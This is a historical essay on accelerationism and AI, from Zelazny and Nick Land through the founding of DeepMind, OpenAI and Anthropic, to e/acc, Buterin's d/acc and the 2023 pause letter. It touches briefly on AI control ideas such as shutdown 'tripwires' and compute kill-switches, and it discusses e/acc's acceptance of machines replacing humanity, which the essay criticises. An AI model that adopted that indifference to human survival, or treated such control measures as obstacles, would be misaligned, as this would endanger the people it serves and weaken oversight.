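In Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), the crew of a colony ship have used their machines to become immortal, and rule the planet they settled as the gods of Hindu mythology. They keep their descendants in medieval conditions and suppress inventions such as the printing press. Zelazny gave the name Accelerationists to a faction who want to share the gods' technology with everyone else. The faction's enemies use machines every day and do not fear them. The quarrel is about who may have the machines, which makes it closer to the Luddites' dispute with the mill owners than to the argument over AGI.

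The critical theorist Benjamin Noys brought the word "accelerationist" into academic debate in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. He used it to criticise a group of French thinkers of the 1970s who thought the way out of capitalism might be to push it further. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further with it, and borrowed the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche. Noys also included Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard in the group.

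Nick Land came closest to connecting this philosophy with AI. In the 1990s he taught at the University of Warwick, where he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and electronic dance music. Land described capitalism as a process in which each change produces further change, until it ends in a technological singularity and AI replaces humanity. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. The group had broken up by the early 2000s, but an anthology of Land's work renewed interest in him in 2011. In 2013 the left-wing writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published an accelerationist manifesto that called for using capitalism's technology to get beyond capitalism.

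Land's forecast resembles that of Hans Moravec and of Hugo de Garis's Cosmists, who also expected machines to supersede people and were prepared to accept it. But he reached it through a theory of capital, while they reached it through robotics and computing. People like rwallace had little in common with either. He wanted rapid progress so that humans could live longer and spread through the galaxy, and he feared a future without them.

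Transhumanists rarely, if ever, used the word "accelerationist" in their writing from 2005 to 2010. For example, rwallace asked for progress "as quickly as possible" without using it. In October 2007, readers argued about what to call these people below *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post by Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, but "accelerationist" was not among the names they discussed.

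The word "acceleration" was common, but it usually described a trend, as in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the name of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. Anissimov called his blog *Accelerating Future*, even though he worried about nanotechnology and unsafe AI. People who thought progress was speeding up by itself had little need of a word for those who wanted to speed it up. Calling the enthusiasts of 2008 "accelerationists" is convenient, but it can suggest that they were an organised party rather than individuals who gave different reasons for haste. It may also suggest a link to Land, or to the white supremacists who later used the word to mean hastening the collapse of society, though there is no sign that either influenced the enthusiasts.

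### The names they chose

Most of the names transhumanists gave themselves did not indicate how fast they thought AI should come. "Extropian" came from "extropy", which Max More and Tom Morrow used as an opposite of entropy. Extropy stood for growth, intelligence and unlimited life. Extropians were likely to want quick progress, but a person could be called one without wanting it.

"Singularitarian" was even less exact. In the early 1990s it meant someone who believed that the Singularity would come. In 2000, Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles" restricted it to people who thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked towards it. In 2005, Kurzweil broadened it to anyone who understood the Singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life. By then the word covered both Kurzweil, who looked forward to each new generation of computers, and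 Yudkowsky, who feared it.

More's term "proactionary" came closest to a position on speed, because it referred to a rule about who must justify a restriction. But someone who thought AGI was very likely to kill everyone could apply that rule and still conclude that AGI should be delayed.

Hughes and, for a time, Carrico used "technoprogressive" for people on the left who supported new technologies but wanted democratic governments to regulate them and spread the benefits. The term was their reply to the libertarians among the extropians, and it concerned power, which Goertzel and Yudkowsky both discussed much less. A technoprogressive could favour fast or slow AI but would want the public to help decide.

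Some people preferred no label. A commenter on Carrico's blog who signed as "Utilitarian" defended research on AI risk at length, but agreed with Carrico that "transhumanist" and "Singularitarian" were distracting and sounded like identity politics. He avoided both words when he wrote under his real name.

### How the dispute looked from outside

*The New Atlantis*, an American journal sceptical of human enhancement, ran a blog about transhumanism called Futurisms. One of its bloggers wrote that he and his colleagues were "supposedly Luddites", and pointed out that he had a degree in computer science and had studied AI and computer security. He was criticising Anissimov, whose site had malware and who had cheerfully admitted knowing nothing about viruses. *The New Atlantis* asked how people who could not keep malware off a blog expected to guarantee the behaviour of a superhuman mind. The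 blogger accepted that Anissimov often called for caution, but thought this made his apparent unwillingness to practise it worse.

An infected web server is very weak evidence about AI, and the Institute's researchers would have agreed that ordinary software is unreliable, since that was one of their reasons for worrying. But the blogger had noticed a real gap between how hard they said the problem was and how confident they were that a small group could solve it.

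The novelist Charles Stross wrote sceptically about the Singularity and suggested that there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Anissimov replied in 2011 that he and his allies would do whatever it took, "within reason", to get a positive Singularity. "Governments are not going to stop us," he wrote, and if one country shut them down they would move to another. The New Atlantis compared this to Marxism, in which the promised future justifies almost any means, and called it the logic of "crusading totalitarianism".

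In the same year, rwallace accused the people around the Singularity Institute of a lethal kind of Luddism, and an outside critic accused one of them, Anissimov, of wanting the Singularity almost regardless of the consequences. Anissimov wanted superintelligence, and he also wanted other people to leave certain research alone until his side had made it safe. Both accusers therefore had evidence, but neither label describes a person who holds both views.

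Carrico objected to what he called "superlative" talk, which turned ordinary hopes for medicine or computing into promises of immortality, limitless wealth and godlike minds. According to the summary that Utilitarian wrote for him to correct, he saw the Singularitarians as a religious cult, disliked the movement's libertarian dogmatism, and thought that transhumanists failed to treat mainstream scientists' doubts as evidence. On this view, it mattered little whether people hoped for a superintelligence or feared one, because both groups took the idea far too seriously.

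One of his readers, jimf, gave the example of a programmer on Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 who in 2004 reproached himself for almost destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. As jimf recalled, nobody on the list seemed to find this absurd. Goertzel's forecast of a Singularity in ten years was a hopeful version of the same overestimate. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had almost no chance of building an AI over Christmas, and also thought that Goertzel had made extreme claims for years. But he believed that published research on the risks could still improve the behaviour of companies and armies that might one day build an AI.

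jimf also quoted Bertrand Russell's advice against fanaticism, which was to hold back from an action that would be disastrous if one turned out to be mistaken. He meant it as a warning to people obsessed with existential risk. Utilitarian answered that money spent on the wrong cause also costs lives, and that requiring probable success would rule out most political work and cancer research. Neither of them mentioned that Russell's rule applies most directly to launching an AGI. A person who worries about AI for no reason wastes time and money, while a person who launches one in the mistaken belief that it is safe may cause the disaster Russell had in mind.

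Utilitarian responded to the charge that the movement was a cult with an infallible leader by listing Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Moravec, among others. He said he could not find a single guru among them because they criticised one another so much. They did criticise one another, as Goertzel did three years later in his essay on the "Scary Idea".

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how dangerous AGI was, but both expected a small number of unusually clever people to build it, and neither planned to ask the public first. Outside critics noticed this, though participants often missed it. Bill Hibbard had been making the same complaint from inside the field since 2003, and had asked for the kind of regulation that Stross later suggested and Anissimov swore to evade.

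## How people worried about AI came to build it, 2010 to 2022

Hardly anyone who feared AGI was asking for the ban that Anissimov was promising to evade. Between 2010 and 2021, people who had met through the Singularity Institute, or had read its arguments, founded or funded three of today's leading AI laboratories. They thought somebody would build AGI whatever they did, and they wanted a careful group to lead its development.

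### Why so few of them asked for delay

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spent two years asking what the Institute's work achieved. GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn made two suggestions for people who would go on building AGI. He defended the Summit as a place to spread the Institute's ideas among AI developers, and he wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

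In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky objected that even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. He preferred "tool" AI, which works out plans for people but does not act on them, and he advised donors not to give to the Institute for the time being. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build, but argued that not trying was worse, because people would then almost certainly get the unfriendly kind. He also thought that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an AI that acted on its own.

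The two men were comparing ways to build AI. That year some LessWrong readers asked why nobody tried to prevent it. One wrote that a delay of ten thousand years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by even 1 per cent, well within the limit Bostrom had calculated in "Astronomical Waste". This reader wanted humanity to work first on surveillance, global coordination, space exploration and limits on dangerous information.

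Muehlhauser answered a similar question much as McGinnis had, saying that AI would be harder to ban than nuclear weapons because the research needs only "a few computers". Even an inspector who could monitor every computer would have to know what dangerous code looked like, which is hard to know before anyone has written it. He thought the money and military power at stake would defeat a worldwide ban anyway.

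Another reader suggested restricting computing as a whole, or even stopping economic growth. Defenders of the Institute's position accepted that weaker computers would delay AGI, but they thought the policy needed something like a world government, because a country that slowed its own computing would quickly fall behind. They did not expect such a government within a century unless somebody used AGI to impose it.

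Some readers disagreed. One thought that an alliance the size of NATO might be enough, because chip factories are so expensive to protect from attack. Others cited the history of cryptography as proof that control fails. The US government had tried to control research on codes from the 1970s and largely given up by the end of the 1990s, since foreign companies sold products that American ones could not. But by the same account, export laws kept Microsoft from building encryption into Windows for more than a decade. The readers who cited this history overlooked how long the policy had delayed encryption before it failed.

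The participants mostly argued about a permanent ban on AGI, which might well need a world government. A delay of five or ten years would need much less, and could be worthwhile by either of Bostrom's ways of counting lives. Their focus on a permanent ban was partly excusable in 2012, because nobody had yet built giant data centres for training AI or knew which research would lead to AGI, so a regulator would not have known where to start.

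The Institute, by then called MIRI, kept to research and recruitment. Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, recorded a conversation that October in which Karnofsky asked who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he needed to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser listed workshops, fundraising and contact with technical people. He added that Paul Christiano, whose later work helped turn language models into products, was developing a branch of mathematical logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop.

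### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for Goertzel, took the danger seriously and wanted to build AGI. In 2009 he wrote that the Institute was "betting on one horse" by trusting in a single, provably correct design, and that it would almost certainly fail. He suggested an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

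That October Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, thought the last slide, titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario", deserved the most attention. In a 2011 interview Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, and guessed that the chance of it causing human extinction soon after reaching human level was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". At the end of that year he repeated his forecast for human-level AGI, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028.

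According to TIME, Legg met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. They meant to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where they hoped to find funding. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, has said that he got Peter Thiel's attention at a party by talking about bishops and knights instead of his company. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile history of the movement, names Thiel as DeepMind's first investor and Tallinn as another important early one. DeepMind attracted both Thiel, who had told the previous Summit that a slow Singularity might be the greatest danger, and Tallinn, who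 worried about an unsafe one.

Legg's plan depended on DeepMind recognising when serious progress was happening, having enough of a lead to stop and work on safety, and staying free to make that choice. Google bought the company in January 2014. The founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but they now worked for a business with competitors and shareholders. Google's ownership also soon gave other people a reason to start a rival.

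### OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed its open letter, and, as Landau-Taylor points out, both helped to found OpenAI that December. Another founder, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written in February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

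OpenAI said it was founded because the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It began as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return for investors. This was a kind of answer to Bill Hibbard's 2003 question about whose purposes a superintelligence would serve, though Hibbard had wanted public regulation, while OpenAI relied on its founders' good intentions. Large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

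OpenAI foresaw the danger of a race. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. The promise applies only late in a race, and OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies.

Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, chiefly hoping to influence how the laboratory dealt with safety, and Karnofsky joined its board. Five years earlier, he had told donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, which published papers rather than building AI.

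Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round. The next year Anthropic received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest.

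Anthropic has given two reasons for building the technology it warns about. The first is that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so studying them requires such models. The second is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Goertzel had used the first argument against the Institute in 2010, when he wanted to learn about safety by building early AGIs. The second is close to Altman's 2015 argument, though OpenAI was now among the developers Anthropic wanted to compete with.

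Such an argument is wrong if a new laboratory speeds up the race too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI from careless builders has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI from a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. A careful laboratory with a one-in-three chance of finishing first lowers the overall risk by about 3.3 percentage points. If its arrival makes everyone hurry enough to add more than 3.3 points to each builder's risk, the world would have been safer without it. Founders can see their own good intentions more clearly than their effect on competitors, so they are likely to overestimate how much their care lowers the risk and underestimate how much the hurry raises it. By 2021 the belief that a careful group should lead had helped to create three competing laboratories.

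### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Landau-Taylor thinks that people who feared AI did more than anyone else to accelerate it. He cites the early money for DeepMind, the conference that preceded OpenAI's founding and the 2017 grant. He also says that from 2015, organisers of effective altruism conferences invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit, and that the movement inspired and sometimes trained a substantial part of the laboratories' best researchers. By his account, the movement's leading figures did not begin to speak publicly against the laboratories until around 2022.

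In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether warning people about AGI might inspire them to build it. He recalled that both knew the argument and called that outcome entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of the warnings would outweigh it. This is one critic's memory of a private conversation, recounted twelve years later, but it fits what supporters were writing at the time. In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky, one supporter said that much of the Institute's mission was to persuade people not to do the dangerous thing. A donor replied that nobody likely to build an AI soon showed any sign of having decided against it. Another reader hoped instead to reach younger people who would otherwise have become AGI researchers. Some young people did change careers because of such arguments, but many of them went to work at the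 new laboratories.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy saying this about a harsh critic, but he was well placed to know why he helped start OpenAI.

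Safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on people's judgements. They wanted to teach it goals that nobody could write down. In their method, a person repeatedly compares two examples of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that continued text into one that answered questions, and released the result as ChatGPT in November 2022.

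The boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, however, had causes unrelated to Yudkowsky. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, entered one in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The University of Toronto team had trained it on two graphics chips made for computer games, using a large public collection of labelled pictures. The correct label was missing from its first five guesses about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Google already had a deep learning team by 2012, and Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. With cheap chips, plentiful data and results like these, large companies would have invested heavily in AI even if the Singularity Institute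 had never existed.

People worried about AI may have brought parts of the boom forward, even though they did not cause it. DeepMind and OpenAI said openly that they wanted AGI when most of the field avoided the word. OpenAI also spent an unusual share of its money on making language models larger. Several future founders of Anthropic worked there on GPT-3, which in 2020 convinced many people that size alone could produce new abilities. Google had comparable models by 2021 but was slow to offer them to the public until ChatGPT forced it to hurry. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, partly to avoid speeding up AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The episode suggests that one laboratory can do little to slow development by holding back when a rival is close behind, although a single release can speed it up considerably.

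People from these circles probably made powerful AI arrive between a few months and several years earlier, but this is a guess, because nobody knows when Google or someone else would have taken the same steps. It is also hard to know how much less safety research there would have been without this group, or whether the leading companies would have cared about extinction at all. Someone like rwallace, who wanted progress as quickly as possible, would have to count any acceleration in the group's favour.

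Landau-Taylor expects the mistake to happen again with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI is supremely powerful, he argues, it will fund AI for military purposes, as it has done with other important technologies. He also sees no point in delaying AI, because he thinks American institutions are getting less competent and would handle AGI worse in ten years than today. This second argument is weaker, because even if institutions do decline, a delay would give researchers longer to learn how to control AI, and he does not explain why they would make no progress.

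### Grace's case for slowing AI down

Three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. She had been one of those people for years. She wrote that the movement was confident enough to try to design a godlike machine, yet gave up on coordination as hopelessly ambitious. She thought the two might be similarly difficult, and that people should not make excuses for avoiding coordination while being enthusiastic about designing the machine.

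She first answers the belief that nobody can stop a valuable technology by listing several that people have held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

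These examples show that restraint is common, but they are less reassuring about whether it is wise or brief. Yudkowsky had once used cases like the vaccine ban against the regulators. Grace found the fear of a permanent halt to AI so strange that she thought she must be missing the reasoning behind it. A ban of about thirty years on a useful vaccine, though not permanent, supports that fear more than she allowed. Apart from weapons that many states still have, few of her examples promised a quick military advantage.

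Grace argues that people often coordinate without any central authority, whereas in 2012 people had assumed that coordination meant a world government. In Grace's examples, hardly anyone eats sand, because nobody wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, accurate information might be enough to stop them, and if opinion turned against AI research, many countries might pass similar laws without a treaty. But the comparison with sand holds only if people come to agree about the danger. Some able researchers think the danger is negligible, and Yudkowsky had earlier worried that a single exception might be fatal.

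Her treatment of the arms race is the most useful part of the essay. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both players ten. One player's average results are:

| Chance of destruction | Both build | Only the rival builds | Only this player builds | Neither builds |
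|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | +9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

If building carries no danger, a player does better to build whether or not the rival does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. If building means certain destruction, a player does better never to build. At a 50 per cent risk, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who trust each other can both wait. With Grace's payoffs, copying is best at any risk between 45 and 90 per cent.

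The numbers are invented, as she says, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. Making extinction ten times worse in the game lowers the first limit from 45 per cent to about 8, so a player has much less reason to start a race. The second limit stays at 90 per cent because, in this game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger the first has already created. Even a player who greatly fears extinction should therefore join a race that has begun. In reality a second builder probably adds to the danger by making both sides hurry, which would lower that limit. The game supports an agreement to wait if each side can check that the other is keeping it, but gives much less support to one country stopping alone.

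Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one setting, unsafe AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a player who works only on safety is sure to lose the race. She found that the player should still work only on safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival's machine. This result depends on the rival using the research. The setting also differs slightly from the question in her title, because the rival does not slow down at all.

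Some of the reasons for silence were social. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that campaigning for slower AI would betray friends in the laboratories, whose goodwill helped to keep safety on the agenda. Grace objected to calling this "defecting". She wrote that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone, and that many of them share the fear, since the median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She added that people outside the safety community could also do the campaigning. She thought strangers were easier to persuade than professors, and that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory heads might be enough for a decent slowdown. The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts against that last hope, because several of their leaders were already convinced of the danger and had concluded that they should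 build faster than the others.

She rejected the charge of Luddism, arguing that if AGI is likely to destroy the world, leaving it out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than leaving out radioactive toothpaste. She added that existing kinds of AI might still help medicine extend people's lives. To the objection that a slowdown might last only a year or two, she replied that eight billion people would have that extra time, that some of them might do something useful with it, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly.

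Grace did not expect regulators to need much understanding to slow AI, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it work. This is true of AI as a whole, but clumsy rules may obstruct the wrong people. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that limits on companies that admit to building AGI might miss companies that build the same thing and call it a tool. He also worried, as Shulman and Sandberg had in 2010, that a slowdown would increase the hardware overhang. Grace had acknowledged that faster progress now might make later progress smoother, and that safety research might be most useful shortly before AGI arrives, so it would be better to save some delay for then. She thought these arguments could go either way. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI would probably be good, and mainly asked people to think about the idea before dismissing it.

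## Effective accelerationism, pause campaigns and talk of pacing, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, a group on Twitter began demanding faster AI development. That December, Grace asked why so few people tried to slow AI down, and by spring 2023 thousands had signed a letter asking for a pause. Both sides reused arguments from the old mailing lists, but ChatGPT had given them a far larger audience.

### Physics, markets and successor minds

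In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a joke on the name of Amazon's founder, announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers approved, several asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he ran Extropic, a start-up designing a new kind of AI chip. The company's name recalls the Extropians.

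In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, tried to derive the movement from physics. They begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more. From this they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. On their account, life copies itself because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps it find energy. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of them. They call the end of this process the "technocapital singularity" and want people to hurry towards it, in accordance with the "will of the universe".

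The mathematics comes from the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. For a change that produces an amount of entropy Δ*S*, Crooks showed that

P(change) / P(reverse change) = exp(Δ*S* / *k*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A change that produces 10*k* of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on e/acc's physics, puts the claim that thermodynamics favours ever more intelligent life at the core of the movement. But Crooks's equation compares a change only with its own reversal. It does not tell anyone which of two different changes will happen, or how soon, and it has no term for intelligence. A forest fire releases the energy in wood much faster than the forest's animals can, and it kills the animals.

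Even if the universe favoured intelligence, people would need a further reason to think this was good. One reader answered Jezos and bayeslord with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her body to nourish younger living things. The founders also face a difficulty that Kurzweil faced earlier. If physics makes the outcome overwhelmingly likely, it is unclear why anyone needs a movement to bring it about.

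Jezos and bayeslord base their argument for markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.1 and half has 0.9, so the average is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 55 per cent, and the average rises to 1.01. With fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.04 and the average rises to 1.04. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a civilisation should let people try as many different things as possible, and that regulation slows progress by making everyone behave alike. They add that regulators have poor information and crude models of a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads through the rest of it. Economists have long used similar arguments against central planning, and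 Max More's "spontaneous order" came from the same tradition.

Market selection of this kind works only if the population survives its failures. If a hundred companies each try something different, and each has a 1 per cent chance of building a machine that kills everyone, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Yudkowsky had earlier raised this worry about a single exception, and the *Notes* do not answer it.

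The founders' main defence is their view of what would come after humans. They write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism", and some of them call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence will have to move into machines to spread among the stars, and that people will one day find attachment to the human form as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also see no need to worry about "zombies", intelligent machines with no consciousness, because they think evolution will put these at a disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and a chess program can beat every human player though nobody supposes it is conscious. If they are wrong, the universe could fill up with machines that nobody, including the founders, has any reason to value.

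### The names for opponents

Jezos and bayeslord called their opponents "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration". The insults now associated with e/acc spread a little later. According to Studio Dirt, "doomers" expect AI to end humanity, "decels" want to slow technology or economic growth, and "safetycels" want safety to come first. The last two sound like "incel", a word for a resentful and lonely man.

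"Luddite" had covered both what people feared and what they wanted done. The new names are in principle more exact, because "doomer" refers to a forecast and "decel" to a policy, and a person can accept one without the other. The founders of Anthropic took the chance of catastrophe seriously and built AI anyway, while a trade union that wants to protect jobs may ask for delay without expecting a catastrophe. In practice, e/acc's supporters used both names for almost anyone who wanted regulation.

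### What had changed since the late 2000s

Some veteran transhumanists saw e/acc as their old movement under a new name. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Giulio Prisco, a former board member of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He thought the movement was mostly about AI for the moment, but really about everything people used to discuss on the extropian lists, such as nanotechnology, uploading and space settlement.

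The agenda is similar, but the reasons differ. For Yudkowsky in 1996, and for Goertzel, a large part of the case for speed was that people were dying every day. The *Notes* hardly mention deaths, and the goal there is to maximise the amount of civilisation and intelligence in the universe. That goal is closer to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which makes e/acc's conclusion surprising, because Bostrom argued there for putting safety ahead of speed. People who accept his values can favour haste only if they think that delay would not reduce the risk, or that humanity's replacement by machines would not count as a loss.

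In the 2000s some people had also wanted AI early so that it could protect the world from nanotechnology or an engineered plague. They usually imagined that one superintelligence or one careful group would be in charge. The founders of e/acc distrust any central controller and expect safety to come from competition between many AIs, in an economy closer to the one Hanson described in his debate with Yudkowsky. Competition may stop any one AI from seizing power, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for preventing a plague.

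Like Thiel and rwallace, Jezos and bayeslord fear stagnation, and they write that keeping civilisation in a static equilibrium is a recipe for catastrophe. Thiel had thought growth was failing for reasons nobody intended, but the *Notes* blame people who want control, including the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. The fear of a slow Singularity thus became a quarrel with identifiable opponents. McGinnis's argument about rivalry between countries is almost absent from the *Notes*, but it soon became the argument politicians heard most. The *Notes*, a founding document of effective accelerationism, also express the indifference to human survival that had set Moravec and de Garis's Cosmists apart from most transhumanists.

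### Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's reply

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and runs a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, gave the movement its best-known text. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023, he defined accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and wanted it to fulfil the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil had presented that law as a fact about history, but Andreessen treated it as something people had to work for. He listed Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, and included existential risk and the precautionary principle in a list of enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people.

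Andreessen revived the argument about deaths that the *Notes* had neglected. He called it "a form of murder" to block an AI that would have saved lives. Goertzel had made the same accusation in 2010 with his remark about his grandma. The argument requires an estimate of how many people a hastily built AI might kill, which Andreessen did not offer. He disagreed with Jezos about successors, insisting that the techno-capital machine serves people and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

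His money may have had more influence than his philosophy. In 2025 his firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the first backers of a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI regulation.

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a sympathetic reply to the accelerationists. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI might be different because it could become a new apex species. He proposed "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that developers should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples included vaccines, air filtering and ultraviolet light against disease; cryptography and more secure software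 against hackers; and tools that help readers spot false claims.

Buterin's position is largely Bostrom's differential technological development of 2002, with a political test added. Buterin favoured defences that people can use without handing power to anyone, because he also feared that a world government or a single company might use safety as an excuse to take control. Bostrom had been willing to see one power in charge if it had good goals.

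Both versions are hard to apply to AI itself, because a program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and which of them benefits more depends on who gets it first. Buterin, like Kurzweil, hoped people would join their minds to computers so that they could keep up. In January 2025 Buterin added a last resort in case stronger legal liability was not enough. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips that stop working unless international bodies approve them every week, and in a crisis those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. A cut of 99 per cent undoes about 6.6 doublings, or ten years of progress at one doubling every 18 months. Although Buterin had begun by defending acceleration, Berglas would have liked this proposal, except that it exempts home computers.

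### From a pause to a ban

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused, and proposed that the laboratories use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks.

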